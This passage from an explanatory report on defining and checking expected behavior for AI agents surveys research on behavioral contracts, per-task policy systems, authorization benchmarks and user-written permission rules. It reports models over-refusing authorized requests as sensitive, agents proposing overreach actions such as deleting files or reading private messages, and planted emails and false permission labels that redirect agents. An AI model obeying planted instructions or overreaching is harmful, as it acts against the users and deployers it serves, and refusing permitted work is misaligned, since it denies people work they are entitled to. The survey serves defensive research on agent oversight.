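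An agent is compliant if it meets two conditions, each with probability at least p. It must break no hard rule during a session, and whenever it breaks more than a fraction δ of the soft rules, it must return to compliance within k steps. Suppose the shop has ten soft rules and chooses p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. The agent may then break one soft rule at any time. If it breaks two at once, it must recover within three steps in at least 95% of conversations.

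Bhardwaj shows why recovery matters with a simple calculation. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, the chance of 100 perfect steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it also recovers from 95% of its violations, the chance that it recovers from every violation in the session is at least:

1 − 100 × (1 − 0.99) × (1 − 0.95) = 0.95

The result depends heavily on the recovery rate, which ranged from 17% to 100% across models in Bhardwaj's tests. At 17%, the same formula guarantees only a 17% chance.

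The paper also models drift, meaning a gradual move away from the specified behavior over a long session. The drift score D runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of rules that the agent is currently breaking with the distance between its recent mix of actions and a reference mix. The model assumes that D changes as follows:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is how fast the agent drifts on its own, γ is how strongly enforcement pulls it back, and σ dW is random noise. Drift levels off where the two forces balance, so its long-run average is α/γ. If α is 0.02 and γ is 0.1, the average is 0.2. Because this is an average, the score will often be higher. The result applies to a real agent only if the agent's drift follows the assumed equation.

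The shop could use its expected frequencies to measure how far the agent's mix of actions has shifted, but a plain count of refunds would be a better alarm. The shop's forecast implies that about 75% of tool calls are lookups, 20% are emails and 5% are refunds. Suppose refunds double to 10% and lookups fall to 70%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure Bhardwaj uses, rises from 0 to only about 0.007 out of 1. The doubling would cost the shop a lot of money, but it barely affects the score because refunds are a small part of the mix.

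Bhardwaj tested the method in 1,980 sessions with seven models. Compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%, and estimated long-run drift stayed below 0.27. Agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed, but agents without contracts had no contract to check for violations.

He and colleagues tested the method as one of the alternatives to Soteria. Between 52% and 93% of runs were free of violations, depending on the model and benchmark, which is well short of a guarantee. On the airline tasks, two of the four models did slightly worse with these contracts than with no safeguard. The difference was only two or three tasks out of 50, so it may be due to chance, and the testers had their own system to promote. A follow-up paper, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), covers several agents working together, where one agent's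 failure may make another's more likely.

### Rules written for each task

People can write all these rules before deployment if they know what the agent is for. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, argue that this is impossible for a general-purpose assistant, whose only fixed purpose is to do what the user asks. No fixed rule on payments would work, for example, because sending money is right if the user asked the assistant to "refund the person who sent me money last week" but theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox.

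*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes a system called Conseca that creates new rules for each request. A language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation and writes the rules, which ordinary software then enforces on the agent. Unlike the agent, the rule-writing model does not read incoming emails or web pages, so an attacker has no easy way to give it instructions.

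Conseca's rule-writing model also receives data that the developer has chosen to trust, such as the company's list of email addresses. For the task of answering urgent work emails, its rules allowed the agent to send email only from the user's account, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. They did not allow it to delete any email. Each rule comes with a reason in plain English that the user can review.

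In a trial with 20 office tasks, an agent with no rules completed 14 on average. With Conseca it completed 12, about as many as under a fixed rule that banned only deletion. Under a fixed rule against changing anything, the agent completed none. Conseca also stopped the agent from obeying a planted email about forwarding messages, except when the user had asked the agent to carry out tasks from urgent emails. Because this test used only one planted email, it shows that Conseca can block such an attack but doesn't measure its overall security.

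Rules based on the request alone can be too narrow. If a user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list that Alice emailed, nobody can tell which tools the agent needs until it opens the email. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe a system that lets a language model revise the rules as results arrive. A solver then compares the old rules with the new ones. New rules that allow fewer actions take effect automatically, but those that allow more need approval.

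Suppose the to-do list asks for a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. Progent asks for approval before adding the Slack tool. Once the agent finds that Alice's username is "alice", Progent limits messages to that name without asking for approval. If a later email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, it may lead the rule-writing model to propose allowing this, but the change still needs approval. On AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The protection depends on the approver, and Progent can also approve every expansion of the agent's permissions automatically.

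### How Sapien uses earlier steps

Conseca and Progent place conditions on individual calls, while Sapien's rules cover whole sequences of calls and can refer to what earlier calls returned. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the rules block any payment unless the agent has already read the invoices, the payee is Acme and the amount appears on an invoice.

Sapien leaves a gap in the rules only when the user has asked the agent to follow outside instructions, such as a to-do list, and fills it after the agent has fetched them. Sapien can also ask a language model a narrow question, such as whether an email accurately summarizes a document. An attacker might fool that model, but its answer can only add a restriction, so the attacker still cannot change the recipient if the other rules fix the address.

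Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models on AgentDojo's 97 short tasks and on Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks involving 32 applications. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer tasks than agents with no rules. They ran the full Toolathlon set with one model, and the success rate with Sapien was within 4% of the rate with no rules.

For the security test, the researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the rules allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They did not measure how often the agent could be tricked. For comparison, they also tested a simpler system that generates a list of permitted tools for each task.

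| Attacks ruled out | Tool list for each task | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 83% to 87% | 93% to 95% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, four models | 23% to 35% | 62% to 85% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32% | 65% |

The tool list did fairly well on AgentDojo because many attacks there need a tool that the task does not. On Toolathlon, the researchers designed attacks that misuse the task's own tools, which a tool list cannot stop. Most of the attacks that Sapien allowed involved content, such as false statements in a report that the agent was supposed to write. It allowed others because the rules were looser than necessary, for example restricting the folder but not the file.

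These percentages hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent, but only if the rule-writing model is sound and accurately turns the request into rules. The request must also come from the real user, the tools must work as documented, and every call must go through the checker. Sapien does not evaluate the request itself, so if the user asks the agent to delete the wrong file, the rules will allow it.

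Sapien also took 43 to 100 seconds per task to write the rules on AgentDojo, depending on the model, which was usually longer than the task itself took. Some rules had errors that couldn't be detected without seeing the data. One required a booking at "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". After a call was blocked on AgentDojo, the agent found a permitted one only 31% of the time.

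### When fixed rules are the better choice

The refund agent does the same few jobs all month, and Tiffany and colleagues accept that fixed rules suit such agents. The shop can write its rules once, get approval from the head of customer service, and test the rules before launch. Writing new rules for each request takes 43 seconds, so doing this for 200,000 requests would add about 2,400 hours of waiting every month, and nobody would have read the rules.

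A more basic difficulty is that, under rules written for each task, the request defines what should happen. That makes sense for a personal assistant, whose user owns the inbox and the bank account. In the shop, a customer makes the request, but the money belongs to the shop. If a customer writes "Refund me $5,000", a faithful rule-writing model would permit that refund, so the deployer has to set the limits.

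A general-purpose assistant can have both fixed rules and rules specific to each task. Its deployer can set a spending cap that applies to every request, and a system such as Sapien can further narrow the permitted actions for each task. Progent already supports both permanent and temporary rules. Fixed rules need maintenance, since renaming a tool or adding an argument can leave a rule that no longer matches any tool call.

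### Telling the model its limits

A deployer can also tell the agent what it may do, hoping it will propose fewer forbidden calls. Sapien does this by showing the agent its rules. On Toolathlon tasks that agents completed both with and without Sapien, they took about 20% fewer steps when shown the rules, perhaps because the rules also served as a plan.

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models use such information. It contains 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair have the same request and documents, but only one is authorized. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The agent should send the list if the software has verified that a colleague wrote the memo, and refuse if the author is an unverified outsider.

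The study tested ten models, first with no information about authorization and then with two additions. One was a label on each document giving its author and whether the software had verified that author. The other was a list of what the current session was allowed to do.

| | No authorization information | Both additions | Both additions and a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized requests refused | 40% | 86% | 100% |
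| Authorized requests completed | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| Both versions handled correctly | 6% | 49% | 63% |

The information made the models much better at refusing but hardly any better at doing what they were allowed to do. Across all combinations, they completed between 61% and 63% of authorized requests. When they failed one, the reason they gave most often was that the material, such as personnel records, was sensitive, even though the session had permission to use it. Some models also misread the list and claimed that a permission was missing. The test's five-turn limit caused part of the shortfall. Without the runs that hit this limit, the completion rate with both additions would have been about 67%.

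Individual models varied widely around the averages. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but refused only 32% of unauthorized ones, while GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorized requests and completed between 33% and 61% of authorized ones. Siu and colleagues ran the tests in April and May 2026, so newer models may do better. The researchers also planted false labels and permissions inside documents, and the models followed them in 25 of 300 runs. A deployer therefore shouldn't rely on the prompt alone.

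The researchers calculated the perfect checker's numbers in the last column by taking the results with both additions and counting every unauthorized call as blocked. Real software could check permissions by looking them up in a list. Checking would be harder when authorization depends on who wrote a document, because the software would need to identify which text led the agent to make the call.

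Even a perfect checker cannot make the agent take an authorized action. If the refund agent refuses a valid claim, it makes no forbidden call, so the checker has nothing to block. The shop could notice this by comparing the number of refusals with the number it expects. It expects the agent to refuse about 7,000 of 60,000 refund requests a month, so 20,000 refusals would be a reason to read some of the conversations.

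## Errors made when people state what they expect

Comparing 20,000 refusals with an expected 7,000 is useful only if 7,000 was a sensible forecast. A checker applies whatever the shop's staff wrote down, including their mistakes. These mistakes fall into five groups, some of which cause false alarms while others cause missed problems.

| Error | Example from the refund agent | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
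| Wrong frequency | Staff expect 67 refunds an hour, but 150 is normal on Mondays | False alarms if the expected figure is too low, misses if it is too high |
| Omitted legitimate operation | Nobody thinks of people returning gifts that someone else ordered | False alarms |
| Rule that is too broad | "Refund any item that arrived faulty", with no time limit | Misses from a broad permission, false alarms from a broad ban |
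| Vague wording | "Within 30 days", with no starting date | Either, depending on how the programmer reads it |
| Preference without a commitment | "Ask a manager about unusual refunds" | Extra prompts, and losses if the manager approves bad refunds |

The effect of leaving an action off the list depends on how the checker treats unlisted actions. The refund agent's envelope bans them, so forgetting an acceptable action causes false alarms. If the checker allowed them, the staff would have to think of every harmful action, and the checker would miss any they forgot.

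Preferences without a commitment don't fit neatly into either of the two outcomes. When a rule sends a bad refund to a manager, the checker has raised an alert, so it hasn't missed the refund, but the shop still loses the money if the manager approves it.

### Wrong frequencies

Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram, in *Software Reliability Estimation under Uncertainty*, give several reasons why forecasts of use go wrong. Engineers have to anticipate what people will do with a product they don't yet have, and a new function can change how people use the old ones. Different groups also use the same product differently. Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova (2003) write in *Sensitivity of Software Usage to Changes in the Operational Profile* that a separate usage profile for each group takes so much work that engineers usually settle for a rough average.

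Musa thought such errors were tolerable, and argued on StickyMinds that a flawed profile is far better than none. The two-operation example that Musa and Williams use to teach the method can show when this is true. The team expects operation A to make up 90% of use and divides its ten hours accordingly, which leaves one fault in A and nine in B. If A's true share is a, the remaining faults, weighted by use, come to:

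a × 1 + (1 − a) × 9 = 9 − 8a

With no profile, the team would spend five hours on each operation, and the weighted total would be 5 whatever the true share. The flawed profile is better whenever A's true share is above one half. If the share is 60%, far below the forecast, the total is 4.2. If it is 30%, the total is 6.6, which is worse than having no profile. In this example, a profile can be badly wrong about the shares and still help, as long as it is right about which operation is more common.

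*Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) makes a similar point about test plans. A plan that is optimal for one profile may perform badly under another, so a tester who is unsure of the profile may prefer a plan that performs acceptably under all plausible profiles. The equal split in the example above is such a plan, because its result is never worse than 5, though it is rarely the best choice.

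In *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors* (1994), Musa also examined how profile errors affect the rate of failures after release. Other researchers studied how these errors affect estimates from reliability-growth models, which fit a curve to the failures that occur as engineers test and fix the software, then extend the curve to predict later failures. The prediction may be wrong if testers use the software differently from customers.

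Chen, Mathur and Rego, in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, simulated programs with a tool that generated random flow graphs, which map the paths a program can take. The tool then introduced errors into the operational profile and computed reliability estimates using two standard models and a version of each that also accounts for how much of the program the tests have covered. The error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile, so doubling the profile error would not simply double the estimate error. Chen, Garg and colleagues, in *Investigating Coverage-Reliability Relationship and Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, report the same pattern for the two standard models.

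In *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996) found that errors in the operational profile did not heavily affect the accuracy of the models' predictions. The size of the effect depended on how accurately they had tested the system. They used a software system whose faults they already knew, so they could compare each model's predictions with the system's actual reliability, and they repeated the comparison with different profiles.

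These findings are compatible because an error can grow nonlinearly and still be small. Pasquini and colleagues' result is more convincing because they had a true figure for comparison, but it comes from one system. Both groups measured how far a flawed profile distorts an estimate, whereas Musa's claim on StickyMinds compares a flawed profile with none. Together, these sources give a deployer some reason to use a rough forecast for estimating reliability, but not to assume that a very large error will do little harm.

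An estimate of an agent's overall failure rate can be close even when the forecast share of each request type is wrong. Suppose the refund agent fails on 1% of order-status requests, 3% of refund requests and 2% of address changes. If the forecast mix is 60% order status, 30% refunds and 10% address changes, the estimated failure rate is 1.7%. If order status and refunds each turn out to be 45% of requests, the actual rate is 2.0%. The forecast refund share was too low by a third of its true value, but the estimate was only 0.3 percentage points too low because the failure rates for the three request types are similar.

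A count is not averaged in this way. If 45% of requests were for refunds, the shop would receive 90,000 refund requests a month instead of 60,000. If the agent still granted 80% of them, it would pay about 100 refunds an hour instead of 67. The shop's alarm at 200 an hour leaves enough room for this error, but an alarm at 90 would go off in an ordinary hour even though nothing was wrong with the agent.

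### Omitted operations

The shop's envelope lets the agent look up only orders placed by the customer who wrote to it. Someone returning a birthday present did not place the order, so the checker would block the lookup. Suppose 1% of all requests come from people returning gifts, and nobody at the shop thought of them.

Omitting gift returns from the expected behavior could change the estimated failure rate by at most one percentage point, even if the agent failed on every one. But a checker would block the necessary lookup every time. An estimate weights each operation by its frequency, so a rare omission has a small effect. A checker applies its rules to every action, however rare, so the number of false alarms depends on how often the omitted operation occurs. The sensitivity studies measured only reliability estimates, so they offer no evidence that an alarm system tolerates omissions.

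Rare operations are also the hardest to forecast. Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova modeled the use of a program as a chain of steps, with a probability for each move from one component to another. They then varied those probabilities and calculated how much the use of each component could change. In an example adapted from European Space Agency software, use of the least-used component, which accounted for 7% of steps, could change by at most 650%. The limits for the other components were between 90% and 125%.

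These figures are upper limits, and the actual change can be much smaller. With the direction of change that keeps every probability positive, use of the rarest component in the example rises by only 17%, the same as for two components that run far more often. The example shows that a forecast for a rare component could be very wrong, but not that it usually will be.

In the same paper, an online store has two types of customer, a heavy buyer and an occasional buyer who reaches the payment step in about 4% of visits. Use of the payment step could change more between the two, in relative terms, than use of any other step. A shift that is small relative to all requests can be several times the size of a rare operation. If the shop expects stolen-account reports to make up 0.1% of requests and they make up 0.5%, the error is less than half a percentage point, but the staff who handle the reports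 have 1,000 cases a month instead of 200. Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova add that rarely used components often handle exceptions and recovery, so errors may matter most for the operations whose frequency people know least about.

Testing may not reveal what the staff forgot. Cavamura Jr et al. (2020), in *Software Operational Profile vs. Test Profile*, found significant variation in how people use software, even when they perform the same operations. They also found signs that tests do not match real use and that faults are concentrated in untested parts. If the shop's staff write both the envelope and the trial requests, they will probably leave gift returns out of both, and the trial will not reveal the omission.

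### An experiment with user-written rules

A person writing a rule for an agent can allow a kind of action, ban it, or put off the decision until a case arises. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied which of these people choose and what happens afterward. The 113 participants, US residents who did not work in the software industry, each spent about 11 minutes supervising a simulated personal assistant through one simulated day. The assistant handled the inbox and calendar in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon, and the remaining travel plans in the evening.

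Everyone saw the same 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user asked for: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, posting publicly about the trip, buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

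Yan compared three permission designs. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed each action before the study, allowing eight and sending ten to the user. A third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

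| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Prompts about required actions, per person | 11 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

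After Yan adjusted for the particular actions and their order, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most of the required actions under all three designs.

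Under automated review, the model sent all seven overreach actions to the user, so a person decided each one, as in the group asked to approve every action. The model mainly reduced interruptions by removing most of the prompts about required actions. User-written rules removed fewer of these prompts, because a rule to ask about spending applies to the required airport ride as well as the lounge pass.

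The rules also saved little time. Participants spent about 31 seconds writing them and 98 seconds answering prompts. People who approved every action spent somewhat longer in total, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Yan expects the savings to grow over a longer period, since people write the rules only once.

### Why the rules blocked so little

The 35 participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of them chose "ask" for all four categories, so they decided nothing in advance.

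The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 of these, and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133. The assistant therefore carried out 148 overreach actions. Stricter permissions would have stopped the 15 that ran without a prompt, but participants had approved the other 133 (90%) when asked.

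Broad categories probably explain some of the participants' reluctance to commit to "allow" or "never". A rule never to spend money would have blocked the ride to the airport, while a rule to allow all spending would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. The "never" rules that participants wrote blocked 11 required actions, which count as false alarms. Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category, 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow". They did not know which actions would come up, so it was reasonable to keep the choice open.

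The participants' earlier answers suggest that the categories were not the only obstacle. Before the simulated day, everyone answered questions about two example actions in each category. In 22 cases, someone who later wrote rules had answered "allow" to both examples in a category or "never" to both. They wrote the matching rule in only 11 of these cases.

Some people also changed their minds when the assistant proposed something specific. On 56 occasions, an "ask" rule led the assistant to request approval for an overreach action after the participant had said it should never do that kind of thing. Participants approved 24 of these requests. The approvals did not break any rule and may have been sensible second thoughts, but Yan did not collect the participants' reasons.

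Participants who wrote rules reported feeling about as much in control as the others. A deployer therefore shouldn't take a user's confidence in rules as evidence that the rules protect anyone.

### How far the result can be trusted

The three designs differed in several ways, including who made each decision, when they made it and how many prompts they saw, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. It covered one scripted day, with no real money or private data at stake, and used only four coarse categories. More specific rules, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients, might have led to more commitments.

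Yan assigned only the initial participants to groups at random, then recruited more people for the rule-writing group to bring it closer in size to the others. Among the 94 participants from the random phase, the differences were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, so the later recruits do not explain the result. However, only 16 of those 94 had written rules.

Participants who wrote rules approved a larger share of the overreach prompts they saw, and the cause is unclear. Only people who had chosen "ask" saw these prompts, so the 67% approval rate excludes the strictest participants, who had chosen "never". Their absence cannot explain the whole difference, because the share of overreach blocked includes everyone. Haste does not obviously explain it either, since people with "ask" rules took about nine seconds per prompt, compared with eight for people who approved everything.

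The definition of overreach is also debatable. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport under every design, and many people would probably be glad of the help. An action can go beyond the request and still be welcome, so blocking less overreach is not always worse. But even without the airport call, the approval rates are 61% for people with their own rules, 40% with automated review and 32% for people asked to approve each action.

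The refund agent's envelope also contains "ask" rules, since the agent sends large refunds to a person. These rules limit the shop's losses only if that person turns some refunds down. A head of customer service may commit more readily than Yan's participants did, because the shop already has a returns policy and the same kinds of request arrive every day. The experiment did not test people in that position.

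### Vague words and the tools they refer to

"Within 30 days" in the returns policy could mean 30 days from the order or from delivery. If it means delivery but the programmer counts from the order, and a parcel takes a week to arrive, the checker will block valid refunds in the last week of the return period. If the programmer makes the opposite mistake, the checker will allow refunds that are up to a week late.

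Some words have no fixed meaning that the programmer could look up. Zhao contrasts factual correctness, which may have an objective answer, with the acceptable tone of an email, which depends partly on what the user requires. A rule that the refund agent must be "polite" could produce both false alarms and misses, and two reviewers might disagree about which results were false alarms and which were misses.

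Tool documentation can also be vague. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel-booking tool that asks for relevant user data. The agent may interpret this differently from the tool's developers and share data that the booking doesn't need. If the envelope permits whatever a tool requires, the checker will miss the unnecessary sharing.

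Even a clear rule such as "never delete anything" needs someone to decide which tools delete things. Yan tested whether a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, could sort tools into categories by their consequences. The model saw each tool's name, description and expected inputs, but not what the tool did when run. Three people independently labeled 120 tools and largely agreed. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100.

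The model chose exactly the same set of action labels as the people for 69.0% of the tools and agreed on the main action for 90.0%. In the 21.0% of tools that account for the difference, the model omitted or added a secondary label, which can still matter. If a tool mainly edits files but can also delete them, and the model labels only the editing, the rule will not cover deletion. Simpler methods did worse. On all 120 tools, matching keywords in the description gave exact agreement for 43.3%, compared with 72.5% for the language model.

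Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each category to measure the effect of the sorting mistakes. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked and stopped 4% of the tools they should have allowed. Sending the model's least confident answers to a person reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Many mistakes remained because the model had been confident about them.

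Yan also had the model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, and five received different action labels on different runs. Ten clear tools always received the same labels. The test set deliberately included hard cases, so error rates on ordinary tools may be lower, but none of the descriptions was deliberately misleading, as an attacker's might be. Yan concludes that the sorter is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. These mistakes could not affect the experiment with 113 people, because Yan had fixed its categories in advance.

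A deployer with only three tools, like the shop, can avoid the problem by having a person label them. Sorting by software matters more for a general-purpose assistant, which may come across new tools while it works. There, a language model may also write the rules, and it can make the same kinds of mistakes a person does.

### Predicting what people would permit

If people write poor rules, software might instead learn from their individual decisions. Wu and colleagues showed 205 people scenarios in areas such as health, finance and entertainment, and asked what data an assistant should be able to share. Participants often had trouble choosing appropriate permissions. Some gave the assistant too much access, which would make a checker miss violations, and some gave it too little, which would cause false alarms.

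People's choices tended to be consistent within a context and often resembled other people's choices. Wu and colleagues used both patterns to build a model that correctly predicted 85.1% of decisions. When the model answered only when highly confident, its accuracy was 94.4%, but it left more decisions to the user. With no record of a person's earlier decisions, accuracy was 66.9%. Adding a record of one to four requests improved this by 10.8%.

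Wu and colleagues looked at particular data in a particular situation, such as booking a flight, while Yan's participants had to make one decision for all private information, and most would not commit to a rule. Both results could hold, since people may have firm views about specific cases and still be unable to state a general rule that covers them. If so, a deployer would learn more by asking about 20 concrete cases than by asking for a policy.

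Even an accurate model that learns from approvals predicts what a person will approve, which may not be what they asked for or what is good for them. If it learned from the people who wrote rules in Yan's experiment, it would tend to approve overreach, because they approved two thirds of the overreach prompts they saw. It would also learn any habit of granting too much access. A similar model for the shop could learn from a manager's past refund decisions, including the careless ones.

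### Security teams without a definition of normal

*Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of security professionals that the security vendor Abnormal AI published in November. Nearly half said their organizations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for normal agent behavior. About two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective, which means few gave an answer in between.

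More than 81% of respondents said they relied to a major or extensive degree on software that flags unusual behavior. About 76% had baselines for how users sign in, but only about half had them for AI agents. Many organizations therefore rely on detecting unusual behavior without having established what is normal for their agents. When asked where they would invest most in behavioral monitoring over the next two years, 43% named agents, more than three times the share for the next most common answer.

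Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in the finding, because it specializes in the kind of monitoring its report promotes. Respondents also rated their own organizations, and a team that calls its baselines extremely effective may not have measured how many attacks or errors those baselines miss. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behavior from software accounts than from people. That is hard to reconcile with the low ratings for agents, unless respondents were thinking mainly of simpler software, such as scheduled backups.

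In Pogorelec's article, a security chief at a software company described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A team might see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it, especially if another process had created the agent for a single job. Without knowing what someone asked the agent to do and whose permissions it used, the team can't decide whether the activity was normal. A written envelope could supply part of that information if each agent has an identity linked to its envelope.

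Expectations about human users can be wrong in the same way. A security leader in healthcare described an authorized user who might access the organization's systems several times in three months and then not return for up to a year. Software that treats a long absence as suspicious would raise a false alarm about someone doing their job. Someone who knew the job could have corrected the expected frequency of access.

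### Remedies and their evidence

Reliability engineers have established procedures for elicitation, or getting people to state what they expect in a usable form. To prevent omissions, Musa and Williams teach engineers to involve an expert for each person or system that can start an operation. They also advise consulting manuals, workflow diagrams and expected users, and including housekeeping operations that reset or clean up data. At the shop, someone who handles returns in January would probably have mentioned gifts. For estimating frequencies, they suggest the Delphi method. This advice comes from experienced practitioners, who do not report comparing profiles made with and without these steps.

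Logs can include cases that experts forget. The shop's inbox, for example, will contain last January's gift returns even if nobody at the planning meeting remembers them. Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova separate profiles based on design documents and similar products from those based on recorded use, and suggest web access logs as a source for online stores. In the study by Wu and colleagues, even a short record of past decisions improved predictions, which is some evidence that such records help with agents in particular. But their model predicted individual choices about sharing data and did not draft rules for a business.

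Logs have gaps too. The shop's logs show how customers wrote to human staff, but people may ask an agent for different things, and the logs don't show which tool calls the agent will make. They also include the staff's bad habits, which an envelope drafted from them could copy, just as a learned baseline would. The shop could draft its list of requests from the inbox, then have experienced staff remove bad practices and add rare cases. It could test the result on older messages not used for the draft, and have someone read every case that the draft rules would block.

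A trial run can also expose errors in the rules, as it did for He and colleagues with Soteria. During the trial, the shop could have the checker report violations without blocking them, and revise any rule that flags acceptable behavior. This mainly corrects false alarms. To find violations that the checker missed, someone has to read a sample of the actions it didn't flag.

Yan proposes several changes to help people commit. Before a user chooses "ask", the software could show which actions would trigger prompts and estimate how often. It could also suggest a narrower rule based on repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones. For reversible actions, it could show a short countdown and proceed unless the user cancels. Yan did not test any of these changes. Suggesting rules from repeated approvals could make matters worse if the approvals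 were careless.

The evidence is weakest on whether these methods produce better envelopes for agents. The sensitivity studies come from conventional software, and Yan's participants were consumers rather than deployers. No published trial appears to have had two groups of staff specify envelopes for the same agent, one with logs and structured elicitation and one without, and then compared the false alarms and misses. A deployer with several similar agents could run this comparison at modest cost.

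## How an envelope goes out of date

An envelope that was accurate on launch day can become inaccurate without anyone editing it. Customers may start asking for different things, the model or a tool may change, or the shop may revise its rules.

| Source of change | Example | Likely sign in the logs | Effect of the old envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' requests | More refund requests after a holiday | The mix of requests shifts, but the agent decides each type as before | Mostly false alarms, from limits on counts |
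| The model | A new version is more generous with refunds | The same requests lead to different actions or decisions | False alarms if the agent acts more often, misses if it makes worse decisions within the limits |
| Tools and permissions | The payment tool starts adding shipping costs to refunds | Errors and extra calls, or nothing at all | False alarms if the format of calls changes, misses if only the tool's behavior does |
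| The deployer's rules | The return period grows from 30 to 60 days | The checker blocks many cases of the same kind | False alarms if the rules loosen, misses if they tighten |

### When customers ask for different things

Suppose refund requests rise from 30% to 45% of the total in the month after a holiday.

| | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Order status | 120,000 (60%) | 90,000 (45%) |
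| Refund requests | 60,000 (30%) | 90,000 (45%) |
| Address changes | 20,000 (10%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| Refunds paid | 48,000 (80% of refund requests) | 72,000 (80%) |
| Refund requests passed to a person | 5,000 | 7,500 |

The shift is too large to be chance, and the agent still pays 80% of refund requests, so the change probably came from the customers.

The alarm threshold of 200 refunds an hour is now only twice the average instead of three times, so a busy afternoon could set it off. The shop could raise the threshold to 300 for the month. If it forgets to lower the threshold afterward, an hour with 290 refunds, more than four times the usual number, won't trigger the alarm.

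The change in usage may also undermine the shop's claim about how often the agent fails. Wohlin, in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, explains that reliability will probably drop when usage changes, because testers concentrated on what they expected users to do. Wohlin proposes a way to estimate the new reliability without repeating the tests:

1. Engineers start with the required average time between failures.
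2. They estimate how many faults each part of the software contained before testing.
3. They record where testing found faults, which gives an estimate of how many remain in each part.
4. They record how long each part takes to run.
5. They estimate how likely each remaining fault is to cause a failure when its part runs.
6. They simulate use under the new profile and record the times between failures.

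In Wohlin's invented example, four telephone services contain an estimated 15 faults. Testing removes seven, and the software meets its requirement of 50 time units between failures. Under the new usage profile, the first six simulated failures come after intervals of 1 to 30 units. The software would no longer meet the requirement, so engineers should look for more faults before the usage changes. Wohlin acknowledges that only experience can show whether the method predicts the reliability users get.

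More simply, the shop could take the failure rate for each request type from its trial and recalculate the average with the new shares. But this works only for types it tested enough times. If gift returns made up 1% of the 1,000 trial requests, the shop tested only ten. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, so if gift returns become common, the shop needs to test more of them.

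Small changes in usage may matter less. Weyns and Runeson (2007), in *Sensitivity of Software System Reliability to Usage Profile Changes*, model a run of the software as a series of moves between states, ending in success or failure. Suppose that, when the software is in state k, users become more likely by d to go next to state l and less likely by d to go to state m. The probability of success, R, then changes by about:

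ΔR ≈ d × vₖ × (sₗ − sₘ)

Here vₖ is the average number of visits to state k in a run, and sₗ and sₘ are the probabilities of eventual success from states l and m. A change in usage therefore matters most at a state the software visits often and where the alternatives differ greatly in reliability.

Weyns (2008), in *Dependability of IT Systems in Emergency Situations*, applies the formula to a 12-state system that succeeds in 98.99% of runs. The software visits one of the states about 9.89 times per run. From there, moving one percentage point of use from the most reliable next state to the least reliable changes the success rate by:

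0.01 × 9.89 × (0.9879 − 0.9899) ≈ −0.0002

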